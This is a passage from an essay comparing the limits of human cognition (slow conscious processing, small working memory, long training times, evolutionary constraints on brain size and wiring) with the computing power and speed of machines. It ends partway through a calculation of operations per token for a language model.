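Zheng and Meister also estimated how fast people think, in bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty such answers can single out one item from about a million (2^20). Someone who takes a few seconds to think of an object for a game of Twenty Questions therefore makes a choice worth about 20 bits, at a rate of ten bits per second or less.

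A fast typist gives much the same figure. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so at 120 words a minute the rate is

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

Slow fingers don't seem to explain why people process information so slowly. In blindfolded speedcubing, a player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record holder needed about 5.5 seconds to take in one of roughly 2^65 arrangements, or 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorised the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in one of about 2^226 possible orders, or 17.7 bits per second. Ordinary people are slower. Volunteers in a large Finnish study typed an average of 51 words a minute, or about four bits per second, according to The New York Times (2024). *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making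 Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) estimates a rate of three to four bits per second for the processes that select what reaches the conscious mind.

Human behaviour uses roughly one in every hundred million bits that the senses take in. A single colour-sensitive cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and one eye has six million of these cells, for a total of about 1.6 billion bits per second.

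Critics object mainly to what the figure of ten bits per second leaves out. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He and Andrew Pruszynski later made their case in a 2025 article, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. But Sauerbrei found the argument for the lower figure "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) adds that every estimate comes from behaviour produced through an ordinary body, so people could form plans or meanings internally at a faster rate that no one has measured.

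The figure is also rough. Zheng and Meister list 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 39 for speech, although they say the true rate for speech is lower because language is redundant. The comparison with the senses also uses two different measures. The typist's rate leaves out whatever is predictable in English, while the billion bits are the eye's raw capacity, including the predictable parts of a scene. Measuring both the same way would shrink the gap, but visual input would have to be extremely redundant to account for a factor of a hundred million.

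The more serious problem for science is that bits measure how many possibilities a choice rules out, which has little to do with its difficulty. A mathematician who spends ten years finding out whether a conjecture is true has, on this measure, produced one bit. The speed limit is therefore a poor measure of the depth of human thought, but it matters a great deal for reading. PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, adds more than a million papers a year. At 20 minutes each, one year's papers would take a full-time reader more than 160 years.

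### What one person can remember

In a 1986 paper, *How Much Do People Remember?*, Thomas Landauer estimated how much information people retain. He used several methods, including tests in which people read a passage and then filled in missing words. He measured how much they had retained by how much better they did than people who hadn't read the passage. People seemed to store one or two bits per second whatever the material, which comes to about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, over a lifetime.

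Other methods give very different answers. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed ten bits per second around the clock for a hundred years would end up with less than four gigabytes. If each of the brain's approximately 10^14 synapses stores roughly five bits, the brain would have room for some 50 terabytes, over 10,000 times as much. That calculation assumes that synapses store memories. Cook (2026) disputes this in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate*, partly because the brain replaces most of the relevant structures in the hippocampus every two weeks. The low and high figures can both be right, since one estimates what people learn and the other what their brains might have room for. Landauer speculated that the spare room makes human recall so flexible.

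What a scientist knows matters more to research than how much their memory could hold. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one set of medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, while another reported that blood flows poorly in patients with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go numb and white in the cold. Both findings had been in print for years, but the two groups of researchers didn't cite each other, and apparently nobody had connected their results. Swanson, who wasn't a doctor, suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial in 1989 found that it helped patients with the primary form of the condition.

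### The years before a scientist can contribute

Learning slowly is a bigger problem when there is more to learn. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, points out that everything a person learns has to fit into well under a million hours. Sotala estimates that a person spends close to two or even three decades of that time preparing to do productive work, depending on the work.

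The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the "burden of knowledge". If each generation has to learn what earlier ones discovered before it can add anything, scientists should start later, specialise more and work in bigger teams. In a 2009 paper, Jones found all three trends among American inventors. Their age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, and the average team grew by about 17% per decade. In another study, of Nobel laureates and great inventors, he estimated that they became active in research at about age 23 at the start of the twentieth century and about 31 at the end. Stefan Wuchty, Jones and Brian Uzzi showed in 2007 that the average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000.

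Later starts could have other causes. Universities have lengthened doctorates and added postdoctoral posts, and funders tend to favour people with a record. Knowledge also gets easier to learn as people simplify and organise it, which is why teenagers can now study calculus that only a handful of people in Europe once knew. New fields can also let scientists make important contributions younger. Jones and Bruce Weinberg found that physicists did their prize-winning work at unusually young ages during the quantum revolution of the 1920s, when much of the old knowledge had become less useful. So the burden is real, but it is heaviest in mature fields. It may also explain why new ideas seem to take more research effort than they used to, but that is a separate argument.

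A late start matters because careers are short. Someone who begins independent research at 31 and retires at 65 has 34 years in which to use an education that took about 25. Their successor then has to learn the same material from the beginning.

### Two mistakes in the record

Scientists, like other people, take mental shortcuts because their minds are limited. *Belief in the Law of Small Numbers* (1971) describes a questionnaire that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave to researchers at two psychology meetings. The researchers were asked to imagine that they had run an experiment on 20 subjects, that it had confirmed their theory with a test statistic of z = 2.23, and that they planned to repeat it with 10 more subjects. They then had to estimate how likely the second group was to give a significant result on its own.

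The median answer was 85%, and only nine of the 84 respondents gave an answer between 40% and 60%. A reasonable estimate is just under half. If the effect is exactly as large as it first appeared, halving the sample divides the expected statistic by √2, to about 1.58. The usual threshold for a one-sided test is 1.645, so the second experiment would fail slightly more often than it succeeded. These respondents were better trained in statistics than most scientists. People who believe small samples are this reliable will run experiments that are too small and then invent explanations when the experiments fail.

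Sometimes a whole field is wrong. For much of the twentieth century doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress, and most were confident that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach. In 1940 Stone Freedberg and Louis Barron saw spiral bacteria in more than a third of their stomach specimens. But in 1954 Eddy Palmer looked at biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no such bacteria, probably because he used a stain that shows them poorly. After his result, researchers largely dropped the question until Robin Warren noticed the bacteria again in 1979. Warren and Barry Marshall grew them in 1982 and linked them to ulcers, and antibiotics eventually became the standard treatment.

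Part of this delay was technical. Flexible instruments for taking fresh samples spread only in the 1960s and 1970s, and microbiologists had only recently learned to grow similar bacteria. But seeing the stomach bacteria required a microscope and a silver stain, and Freedberg and Barron had both. A sceptic could have repeated Palmer's survey with the better stain in any year after 1954. Nobody looked properly for a quarter of a century, mainly because nearly everyone thought they already knew the answer.

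Errors like these are less fixed than the span of working memory. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* draws on a 1992 survey by the psychologist James Shanteau, which sorted professions by how well their experts judge. Astronomers, physicists and mathematicians were among the good judges, and behavioural researchers and stock brokers were among the bad ones. Experts tend to judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. A psychologist who used pen and paper to work out the odds of a successful replication would also avoid the mistake that Tversky and Kahneman found.

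### What paper, computers and teams have already fixed

Mental arithmetic shows how much difference paper makes. The school method for 4,729 × 3,856 is to multiply 4,729 by 6, 50, 800 and 3,000, then add the results.

| Multiply 4,729 by | Result | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 28,374 | 28,374 |
| 50 | 236,450 | 264,824 |
| 800 | 3,783,200 | 4,048,024 |
| 3,000 | 14,187,000 | 18,235,024 |

This takes 16 one-digit multiplications with their carries, and then three long additions. The four results in the middle column are intermediate, and so are the first three running totals. There is most to remember midway through, after multiplying by 800 but before adding the result. At that point, a person needs the old total (264,824), the new product (37,832 and two zeros), the original 4,729, and the 3 they have yet to multiply by. That is 16 digits without the zeros, even if they forget each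 digit as soon as they no longer need it. Most people lose track well before this. Expert mental calculators use cleverer methods and have practised for years.

With pencil and paper, the same person can multiply 9 by 6, write down 4, carry 5 and move on, never having to remember more than a digit or two. The method also works for two 100-digit numbers, although the 10,000 small multiplications would take all day. Memory is no longer the limit, but time is, and a computer removes that limit too. Bensinger's example of people struggling to multiply in their heads is therefore good evidence that the brain is weak at arithmetic, but hardly any evidence that this weakness holds back science today.

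Notation also reduces how much people have to keep in mind at once. James Clerk Maxwell's 1865 theory of electromagnetism had 20 equations. Oliver Heaviside later rewrote the core of it as four, using one symbol for each field instead of separate symbols for its components. Students can now think of the theory as a few chunks. Databases store far more than any scholar could memorise, and statistical software easily handles interactions among dozens of variables.

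These tools don't solve a harder part of the problem. Halford's participants could look at bar charts, so they didn't need to remember the data, but they still couldn't grasp how five variables fitted together. Software can calculate a five-way interaction, but a person has to understand the output a few pieces at a time. Search engines have a similar limit because they find what people ask for, and before Swanson nobody had a reason to search for fish oil and numb fingers together.

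A team can know more than any one person. Teams work best when a problem divides into parts, so that a chemist and a statistician can each do what they're good at. But Griffiths notes that people can't transfer the contents of one brain directly to another, so teammates have to share what they know through speech, writing or pictures. An idea that depends on two pieces of specialist knowledge may never occur to a team if each member has only one. The limits that still matter most for science are therefore how many things a person can relate at once, how long learning takes, and what people fail to notice.

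### Do limits make people better thinkers?

There is a serious case that the limits that handicap human thinking also make it good. Griffiths, a cognitive scientist at Princeton, traces much of what is distinctive about human intelligence to three limits. Lives are short, so people have to learn from few examples. A brain has a fixed amount of computing power, so people break problems into parts and reuse old solutions. People can't copy their thoughts into each other's heads, so they developed language, teaching and institutions such as scientific journals.

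The Rubik's cube is one of his examples. A computer can solve any scrambled cube in at most 20 moves by using a huge table of stored solutions. The fastest human methods need around 50 moves, but they fit in a short booklet. They are far easier to describe, learn and teach, qualities that most scientists want in a theory.

Griffiths makes the idea precise with a theory called rational metareasoning. A perfectly rational agent with unlimited computing power simply picks the action with the highest expected value. A limited one also has to decide how much thinking to do, so it picks the computation *c* with the highest value of

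(expected value of the action that looks best after *c*) − (cost of *c*).

A shortcut that is sometimes wrong can score best on this formula because it takes little computation. Griffiths uses this to argue that limited computation explains both why psychologists see people as error-prone and why computer scientists admire how efficiently people solve so many kinds of problem.

Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep abstractions because they can communicate so little. His 2017 paper *Living Together* describes an intelligence's "embodiment factor", the ratio between how much it can compute and how much it can communicate. A human brain computes a great deal but communicates very slowly, while computers can share much more of what they process. People cope by modelling what their listener already knows and leaving it out. A scientific law is an extreme case of such compression, since it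 reduces a huge number of observations to a line that one person can tell another.

A limit can have useful effects and still be a limit, just as losing one's sight is still a loss even though it often sharpens the use of hearing. People with less working memory don't reason better, as they should if narrow capacity produced good abstractions. Michael Kane, David Hambrick and Andrew Conway reanalysed 14 data sets in 2005 and estimated a correlation of 0.72 between working-memory capacity and the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Working-memory capacity varies little among people, so this can't settle what a mind with a thousand times the capacity would be like. Writing may be a better test, because it hugely expanded what people could store and share, and algebra and theoretical physics flourished after it.

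Experiments with neural networks give conflicting evidence on whether a limited memory helps a learner find structure. In 1993 Jeffrey Elman trained small networks on sentences with complicated grammar. They failed when they had their full memory from the start and succeeded when he restricted it at first and expanded it gradually. In 1999 Douglas Rohde and David Plaut ran similar experiments, and their networks learned the grammar without this restriction, often better than with it.

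Machines also have an advantage over people, who can't choose the limits on their working memory. Engineers can force a program to compress what it knows, for example by passing data through a narrow layer of a neural network, and can remove the restriction when it gets in the way. Griffiths expects machines free of human limits to have a different kind of intelligence, but he doesn't argue that they would be worse at solving problems. He says they may need human-like traits where they face human-like constraints.

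Griffiths's examples of such constraints include particle physics and cosmology, where data can be very scarce. A learner with little data needs good expectations about what the answer will look like. Griffiths suggests that evolution gave people some of theirs, much as training on a large data set prepares a model for a new task. A large memory won't supply those expectations, so machines will have to acquire them some other way to beat people in these fields.

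## How evolution constrained the human brain

People with more working memory tend to reason better, so it is odd that humans haven't evolved more of it. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) consider drugs and gene therapies that might improve healthy people, and ask why humans haven't already evolved each change if it is such a good idea. If there is a good answer, it is believable that the change would be an improvement, but if nobody can think of one, it probably has a hidden drawback.

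Natural selection spreads genes whose carriers leave more surviving descendants than their neighbours do. It favours clear thinking only when that does more to help people survive and have children than to hinder them. A mutation that made people much better at reasoning would die out if it also caused their babies to starve. Selection can also act only on variants that already exist, so a successful brain has to be better only than the existing alternatives, and it may be far from the best possible.

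Bostrom and Sandberg sort the good answers into three groups. Trade-offs may have changed, because a design that suited African hunter-gatherers may not suit people with supermarkets and hospitals. People's goals may also differ from spreading their genes, which is why they value contraception. Finally, evolution could not produce some designs. DNA codes for proteins, which work in water and can apply only weak chemical forces, so no animal can grow a titanium skeleton or a silicon chip.

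These answers can explain why the human brain could be improved on, but they don't show that engineers can do it. In the authors' comparison, fitting new wheels to a car is much easier than building a car from scratch. A memory drug is like the new wheels, while a machine scientist is more like the whole car.

### Energy and food

The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight and uses about a fifth of the energy the body burns at rest, or roughly 20 watts. In newborns its share is about 60%. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, calculated how long a primate would have to eat each day to support a given brain on raw food. Their model sets the energy an animal takes in equal to the energy it needs:

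H × 25.4 × M^0.526 = 70 × M^0.75 + 6 × N

Here H is the hours of feeding per day, M is body mass in kilograms, and N is the number of neurons in billions. The left side, fitted to 11 species from marmosets to gorillas, is the food a primate can gather. The right side is the body's energy needs plus the brain's, which are 6 kilocalories a day for every billion neurons.

A 70 kg person with 86 billion neurons needs 2,210 kilocalories a day, 1,694 for the body and 516 for the brain. A primate of that size gathers about 237 kilocalories an hour, so it would have to eat for more than nine hours a day. Gorillas average nearly eight hours and sometimes reach ten. Their brains are limited to a small size relative to their bodies, because a body's energy needs grow faster than the food it can gather. For its brain to make up 2% of its weight, a gorilla would need another 122 billion neurons and over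 two more hours of eating each day. The researchers think our ancestors escaped this limit by cooking, which makes food easier to chew and digest.

Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016), in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, reject both the cooking hypothesis and the trade-off between body and brain. In their version of the model, the food an animal finds per hour depends on its diet and skill instead of its size. A gorilla whose weight fell from 110 kg to 100 kg could then support about 60 billion neurons, up from 33 billion. They also point out that the earliest strong evidence of controlled fire dates from about 790,000 years ago, long after human brains had begun to grow.

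The gorilla example generously assumes that the lighter animal still finds as much food. But the objection is fair for humans, since the original curve describes animals that live mostly on plants. Kraft (2021) argues that skilled foraging brings people more energy per hour, and that sharing food made this risky way of life possible. Pontzer, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history*, add that humans burn energy faster than other apes. Hardly anyone disputes that our ancestors' neurons needed a lot of energy, but researchers disagree about how our ancestors obtained it.

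The trade-off between brain size and energy has clearly changed. At the same energy use per neuron, another 86 billion neurons would need 516 kilocalories a day, about as much as a sandwich contains. Computers get their energy from the grid and don't need to forage. It is less clear how much more intelligent a larger brain would have made us. Bostrom and Sandberg give a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability among living people, so size accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in ability.

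### Birth and childhood

A human baby is born with a brain less than 30% of its adult size, while a newborn chimpanzee's is about 40%. In 1960 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn proposed an explanation that he called the obstetrical dilemma. He argued that walking upright had narrowed the pelvis while brains were evolving to be larger, so babies had to be born at an earlier stage of development to fit through.

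*Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality* (Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues, 2012) argues that the mother's energy supply, rather than the width of her pelvis, limits how much a baby's brain can grow before birth. Human pregnancy lasts 37 days longer than expected for a primate of the mother's size. A baby with a brain as developed as a newborn chimpanzee's would need a pelvis about 3 cm wider, which is within the range of living women, and the researchers found no evidence that wider hips make walking less efficient. They propose that labour begins when the fetus needs more energy than the mother can supply. By their account, she can sustain energy use of at most about 2.1 times her resting rate before pregnancy.

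That ceiling came from measurements of 12 British women. Cordey, Webb and Haeusler (2023), in *Take it to the limit*, pooled 12 studies of 303 women and found that average energy use exceeded the ceiling in about a third of them. Energy use also kept rising towards the end of pregnancy, when it should have levelled off. They calculated that a fetus would have to weigh about 4.9 kg at 40 weeks to reach the ceiling, and few babies are that heavy.

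Newer work brings the pelvis back into the explanation, with less emphasis on walking. In *The genetic architecture of and evolutionary constraints on the human pelvic form*, Xu, Kun and colleagues measured the pelvis in scans of 31,115 people. Women with narrower birth canals had more emergency caesareans. Wider canals were associated with a slower walking pace and with more incontinence and prolapse, because the pelvic floor muscles have a larger gap to support. The study found no link between pelvis shape and length of pregnancy. According to the University of Vienna's *Rethinking the obstetrical dilemma* (2026), wider hips barely change the energy needed for walking but heavily strain some hip muscles. The University of Tokyo's *Rethinking Birth and Bipedalism* (2026) describes a study of Neanderthal pelvises that also points to the pelvic floor. Neanderthals and modern humans had similar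 birth canals, although the outer parts of the pelvis, which matter for walking, differed.

Most of the brain's growth comes after birth, so a species could still evolve a larger adult brain by growing it for longer, whatever limits the newborn's brain. But this lengthens childhood, when the brain needs a lot of energy and the child depends on others. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the brain's demand for energy peaks at around age five, when it accounts for about two thirds of the energy the body uses at rest. The body grows slowly at that age, apparently because the brain is using so much energy. Each additional year before adulthood was also another year in which predators or famine might kill a child before it could reproduce.

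The trade-offs around birth and childhood have also changed. Surgeons can deliver a baby that wouldn't fit through the birth canal, and most children now survive to adulthood. A machine isn't limited in size by the birth canal and doesn't need a parent to carry and feed it while it learns.

### Wiring

Neurons send signals along thin fibres called axons, and a brain has to trade signal speed against the space axons take up. In a bare axon, speed rises with the square root of the diameter, so doubling the speed takes four times the diameter and 16 times the volume. Many axons have a fatty coating called myelin, which makes them much faster for their size, but doubling their speed still takes roughly twice the diameter and four times the volume.

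Axons can't become much thinner either. They carry signals by opening channels that let charged atoms through, and these channels sometimes open by chance. One stray opening makes no difference in a thick axon, but the neuroscientist Aldo Faisal and colleagues calculated in 2005 that it could set off a false signal in an axon thinner than about a tenth of a micrometre. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that human axons may already be at or close to their physical limit.

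Larger brains need disproportionately more wiring. Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski found in 2000 that across mammals, the volume of white matter (the long-distance connections) grows as the 1.23 power of the volume of grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and local connections. Doubling the grey matter therefore takes about 2.3 times as much white matter. Signals also have further to travel in a larger brain. Adding neurons would have made our ancestors' brains bulkier, slowed communication within them, and made them use more energy.

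Evolution could not give brains fast wiring, because no animal can make copper wire or optical fibre. Bostrom and Sandberg warn against overusing this kind of explanation, because evolution may have been able to produce the same ability by other means. For example, the material neurons are made of can't explain why people are so bad at long multiplication, since neurons perform the much harder calculations needed to catch a ball.

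Some brains have much better layouts than others made of the same materials. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* reports that a human brain has about ten times as many neurons as a rodent brain of the same size would have. The rodent layout was therefore far from the best that biology could do, and nobody has shown that the human layout is the best.

### Changes that have to come all at once

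Evolution works through small changes, and each one has to be useful, or at least harmless, when it appears. A species can therefore get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change would make worse, even if a large change would make it better. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest the human appendix as an example. Before surgery existed, people would probably have been better off without an appendix, because appendicitis killed the young. But a smaller appendix becomes infected more easily, so natural selection couldn't gradually eliminate it.

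The eye may be a similar case. In humans and all other vertebrates, nerve fibres run across the front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap, which causes a blind spot. In octopuses, the fibres run behind the cells, so there is no blind spot. The vertebrate arrangement may have some compensating benefits, but an eye halfway between the two would probably be worse than either.

The evolution of the brain could have become stuck in similar ways. For example, greater working memory might require new circuits, new ways of controlling attention and a longer childhood, with little benefit until all of them were in place. Nobody knows whether this is why working memory is limited, and any such argument about a particular mental ability is partly guesswork.

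Local optima also kept evolution from reaching some designs that engineers can reach, because engineers can work backwards from the result they want and change several parts at once. This difference is smaller for AI than for most machines, because training also improves a model through many small adjustments. But developers can choose a different architecture and train again from the beginning, while a species cannot return to an ancestral form and evolve along another route.

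### Did anything select for science?

Bensinger's third premise is that evolution never selected the brain for science. Taken literally, this is almost certainly true, because modern science is only about 400 years old, or 16 generations. Bostrom and Sandberg cite estimates of how long a useful mutation takes to spread from one in 10,000 people to half the population. A mutation that improves fitness by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, and one that improves it by 10% takes 92 generations. By the same arithmetic, a gene for scientific talent could have spread that far in 16 generations only if its carriers had nearly 60% more surviving children than other people, and there is no sign that scientists ever have.

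Writing is about 5,500 years old, which would be long enough for some selection for reading, but until recently few people could read. Numbers mattered little to most of our ancestors. Bostrom and Sandberg say hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to five or ten. They also suggest that people evolved more to notice a possible predator moving at the edge of their vision than to concentrate for hours on something abstract.

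But selection may well have favoured the kinds of reasoning that science uses. Louis Liebenberg, who spent years with San hunters in the Kalahari, argues that tracking is a form of science. A tracker sees a few marks in the sand, forms a hypothesis about what the animal was doing, predicts where the next sign will be, and goes to look. By about 300,000 years ago, toolmakers were planning several steps ahead, shaping a stone so that one final blow would knock off a flake of the shape they wanted. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued in 1976 that living with other clever primates was harder still, because each tried to predict what the others would do. Bostrom and Sandberg accept that general cognitive ability may have been useful and selected for.

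It is harder to show that these skills required general causal reasoning. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues asked volunteers to move weights along the spokes of a wheel so that it would roll down a track faster. Each volunteer could see the previous person's last settings. After five people, the wheels were much faster, but the volunteers understood how they worked no better than the first ones had. People may have developed bows and boats in the same way, by keeping whatever worked. Tracking supports Liebenberg's view better, because each trail is new and a tracker can't find the animal by copying the last hunt.

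Experiments also suggest that people reason better about some subjects than others. In a classic puzzle, people see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and have to choose which to turn over to test a rule about them. The right strategy is to look for cases that could break the rule, which is also how a scientist should test a hypothesis. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox found that nearly three quarters of students solved a version about who was old enough to drink beer, while none solved the abstract version, which requires the same logic. Some psychologists think the drinking version is easier because people evolved to detect cheats. Others think it is more familiar, or makes the question clearer.

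Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011 that reasoning evolved mainly to persuade other people and to judge their arguments. Someone who wins arguments gains allies whether or not they are right, but a scientist who talks colleagues into a false theory sets the field back. If Mercier and Sperber are right, people tend to look for evidence that supports their own side partly because reasoning evolved to do so.

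The premise therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Bensinger draws from it. People do science with abilities that evolved for dealing with animals, tools and each other, and these abilities carry over surprisingly well to new tasks. Most adults can learn to drive a car, for example, although humans didn't evolve to do so. The abilities probably carry over least well to large numbers, probabilities and objects, such as electrons, that behave unlike anything on the savannah.

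The order in which machines caught up with people fits this view. In 1988 Moravec observed that it was easy to make computers play draughts well and very hard to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old. He thought this was because animals had been evolving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought was recent. If he was right, mathematics should be among the easier human skills for machines to surpass. The evidence is only suggestive, because mathematics and board games are also easy to describe to a computer and to score.

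### Is the brain already near a physical limit?

All of this assumes that evolution left a lot of room for improvement. Jacob Cannell's 2022 essay *Brain Efficiency* argues that it left much less, at least in energy efficiency. If the brain uses a million times more energy than physics requires, computer hardware could still become about a million times more energy-efficient after it matches the brain. That could take two decades at the ordinary pace of progress, and AI might make it happen much faster. If the brain is already near the physical limit, hardware that matches it will have little room left to improve, and a sudden leap beyond human level becomes less likely.

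The dispute begins with Landauer's limit, a result in physics which states that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature, this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. With 20 watts, a brain could erase up to about 7 × 10^21 bits a second, or over 30 million for each of its roughly 2 × 10^14 synapses. A synapse receives only about one signal a second, so the brain looks extremely wasteful. Yudkowsky estimated in 2021 that it was about a million times less efficient than the limit. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* quotes a passage in which Cannell attacks this claim.

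Cannell replies that this is the wrong comparison. A bit that has to be fast and reliable takes about 50 times the minimum energy. A synapse also multiplies an incoming signal by the strength of the connection and adds the result to a running total, which takes far more energy than changing one bit. Most of the energy in brains and chips goes into moving signals along wires. After counting all this, he estimates that the brain's energy efficiency is within about a factor of ten of what conventional hardware could achieve.

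His critics say that these costs come from the particular wires and circuits he assumes, and that physics doesn't require them. Yudkowsky also pointed to the thousands of molecules and charged atoms that neurons release and then pump back to pass on a single signal, and asked why an efficient machine would need so many. Physicists who spoke with Open Philanthropy were sceptical too. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert expects the machinery that sends one bit along an axon to be very far from the theoretical limit. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit.

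The critics seem to be right about Landauer's limit, but Cannell's claim is about conventional computers, and for those he may be roughly right. An engineer who has to use ordinary wires can't get the energy savings of a completely different kind of computer. During the debate, someone offered a $250 prize for checking Cannell's technical claims, which would go to whoever moved the debate forward, whether or not they were right.

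Even if Cannell is entirely right, the limit he describes applies to calculation per watt, and a machine can use more watts. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* illustrates this with birds and planes. An airliner uses vastly more fuel than a goose, but it carries hundreds of people across an ocean. Efficiency is output divided by some input, so a design can be efficient by one measure and inefficient by another. Calculation per watt mattered a great deal to our ancestors because food was scarce, but a laboratory looking for a new drug cares more about how soon it gets an answer and the total cost of the project.

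### Twenty watts and a hundred megawatts

A large data centre might use 100 megawatts, five million times the power of a brain. It would do five million times as much calculation only if its chips were as efficient as neurons, and their relative efficiency is unknown because nobody knows how much calculation a brain does.

In a 2020 report, Carlsmith estimated in several ways how much computing power it would take to match the brain's abilities. One way is to count signals at synapses. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receives 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and a computer might need 1 to 100 arithmetic operations to imitate the effect of each signal. Multiplying these figures gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, and put the chance that it would take more than 10^21 at under 10%.

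Chips from around 2025 can do very roughly 10^12 operations a second per watt, including the power for cooling, so a 100-megawatt data centre can do about 10^20 operations a second. The last column assumes electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Operations per second to match a brain | Brains matched by the data centre | Power per brain matched | Electricity per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10 million | 10 watts | 2 cents |
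| 10^15 | 100,000 | 1 kilowatt | $2.40 |
| 10^17 | 1,000 | 100 kilowatts | $240 |
| 10^21 | One tenth | 1 gigawatt | $2.4 million |

At Carlsmith's middle figure, chips need 50 times as much power as a brain to do the same work, but the data centre can still do the work of 100,000 brains. Poor energy efficiency would hardly matter then, although the chips cost far more than the electricity. At the highest figure, the data centre couldn't match one person. Wolpert's and Riedel's doubts count against that figure, because a brain that wastes most of its energy can't be doing close to the maximum calculation that 20 watts allows.

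The table counts only arithmetic. Chips often sit idle until data arrives from memory, so a real data centre runs below its peak speed. Each row also assumes that someone has written or trained software that uses the arithmetic as well as the brain does, which Carlsmith warned might be very hard.

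## Speed and size

A data centre that can do the arithmetic of 100,000 brains doesn't necessarily think faster than one brain, because it could be running 100,000 slow thoughts at once. Writers who argue that machines will also think faster usually compare the components of brains and computers. The best-known comparison is Bostrom's, in a passage from *Superintelligence* that AI Impacts reprints. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs through two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Axons carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, and light travels 2.5 million times faster. These figures are sound, but inferring the speed of thought from them takes some care.

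### How large a fast mind could be

Bostrom uses signal speed to work out how big a mind could be. Suppose any two parts of it have to be able to exchange a question and an answer within 10 milliseconds. A signal then has 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the greatest possible distance across is

- for a brain, 120 m/s × 0.005 s = 0.6 m
- for an optical computer, 300,000,000 m/s × 0.005 s = 1,500 km

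Bostrom's volume for the optical machine corresponds to a sphere about 1,050 km across, the size of a dwarf planet. That diameter would be consistent with signals moving at 70% of the speed of light, roughly their speed in glass fibre.

Signal speed may leave the human brain less room to grow than its length of about 17 cm suggests. The thickest, best-insulated nerve fibres in the body carry signals at 120 metres a second, but many of the brain's thin, bare axons carry them at only about one metre a second. At that speed, a signal takes about a third of a second to cross the brain and return.

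The example also overstates the machine's advantage, because it allows both systems the same 10 milliseconds. A neuron can fire twice in that time, while the processor completes 20 million cycles, and light travels only 15 cm in each cycle. Sandberg, Bostrom's co-author on *The Wisdom of Nature*, points out that faster systems have to become smaller to avoid long delays. A computer the size of a dwarf planet would therefore work less like one fast mind than like a crowd of minds exchanging letters. This hardly matters at the sizes people build, because a signal can cross a 300-metre data centre and return in two or three millionths of a second, far less time than a neuron needs to fire twice.

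### The hundred-step rule

Slow neurons also limit how many consecutive steps of thought the brain can take in a short time. People can react to what they see or hear within a few hundred milliseconds. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, noted that this is only about 100 times as long as a neuron takes to switch, so the brain can't take much more than 100 steps in a row before reacting. *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* adds that the best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for such tasks and were far less general. The brain needs so few because billions of neurons can work on each step at once.

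Some calculations can't be split into parts that run at the same time. In 1758 Alexis Clairaut, Nicole-Reine Lepaute and Jérôme Lalande calculated when Halley's Comet would return. They had to follow it step by step along its orbit under the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. Each position depended on the one before, so having a billion neurons working in parallel was little help. The work took them about six months, and the date they predicted was a month too late. A laptop can do the same calculation almost instantly.

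Feldman's rule is about simple behaviours, and it doesn't limit how long a chain of reasoning can eventually get. At 100 steps a second, a person could take 360,000 steps in an hour of thought. Scientists can also use laptops for fast calculation, but they lack the combination Bostrom describes, a mind with both fast serial calculation and the ability to recognise patterns built in. A physicist with a hunch has to stop, write some code, run it and read the output, and many hunches aren't worth that effort. A machine with both abilities could test those hunches as it reasoned.

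Language models have a similar limit. A model passes each token through a fixed sequence of layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model). To take a longer chain of steps, it has to write a token, read it back and go through the layers again. This is a large part of why models do better on hard problems when they write out their working first.

### From clock ticks to words

The ten-million-fold ratio compares a neuron's firing with a tick of a clock, and neither is a thought. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* describes a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion weights, of which it uses 49 billion for each token. Each weight takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition:

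49 billion × 2 ≈ 100 billion operations per token

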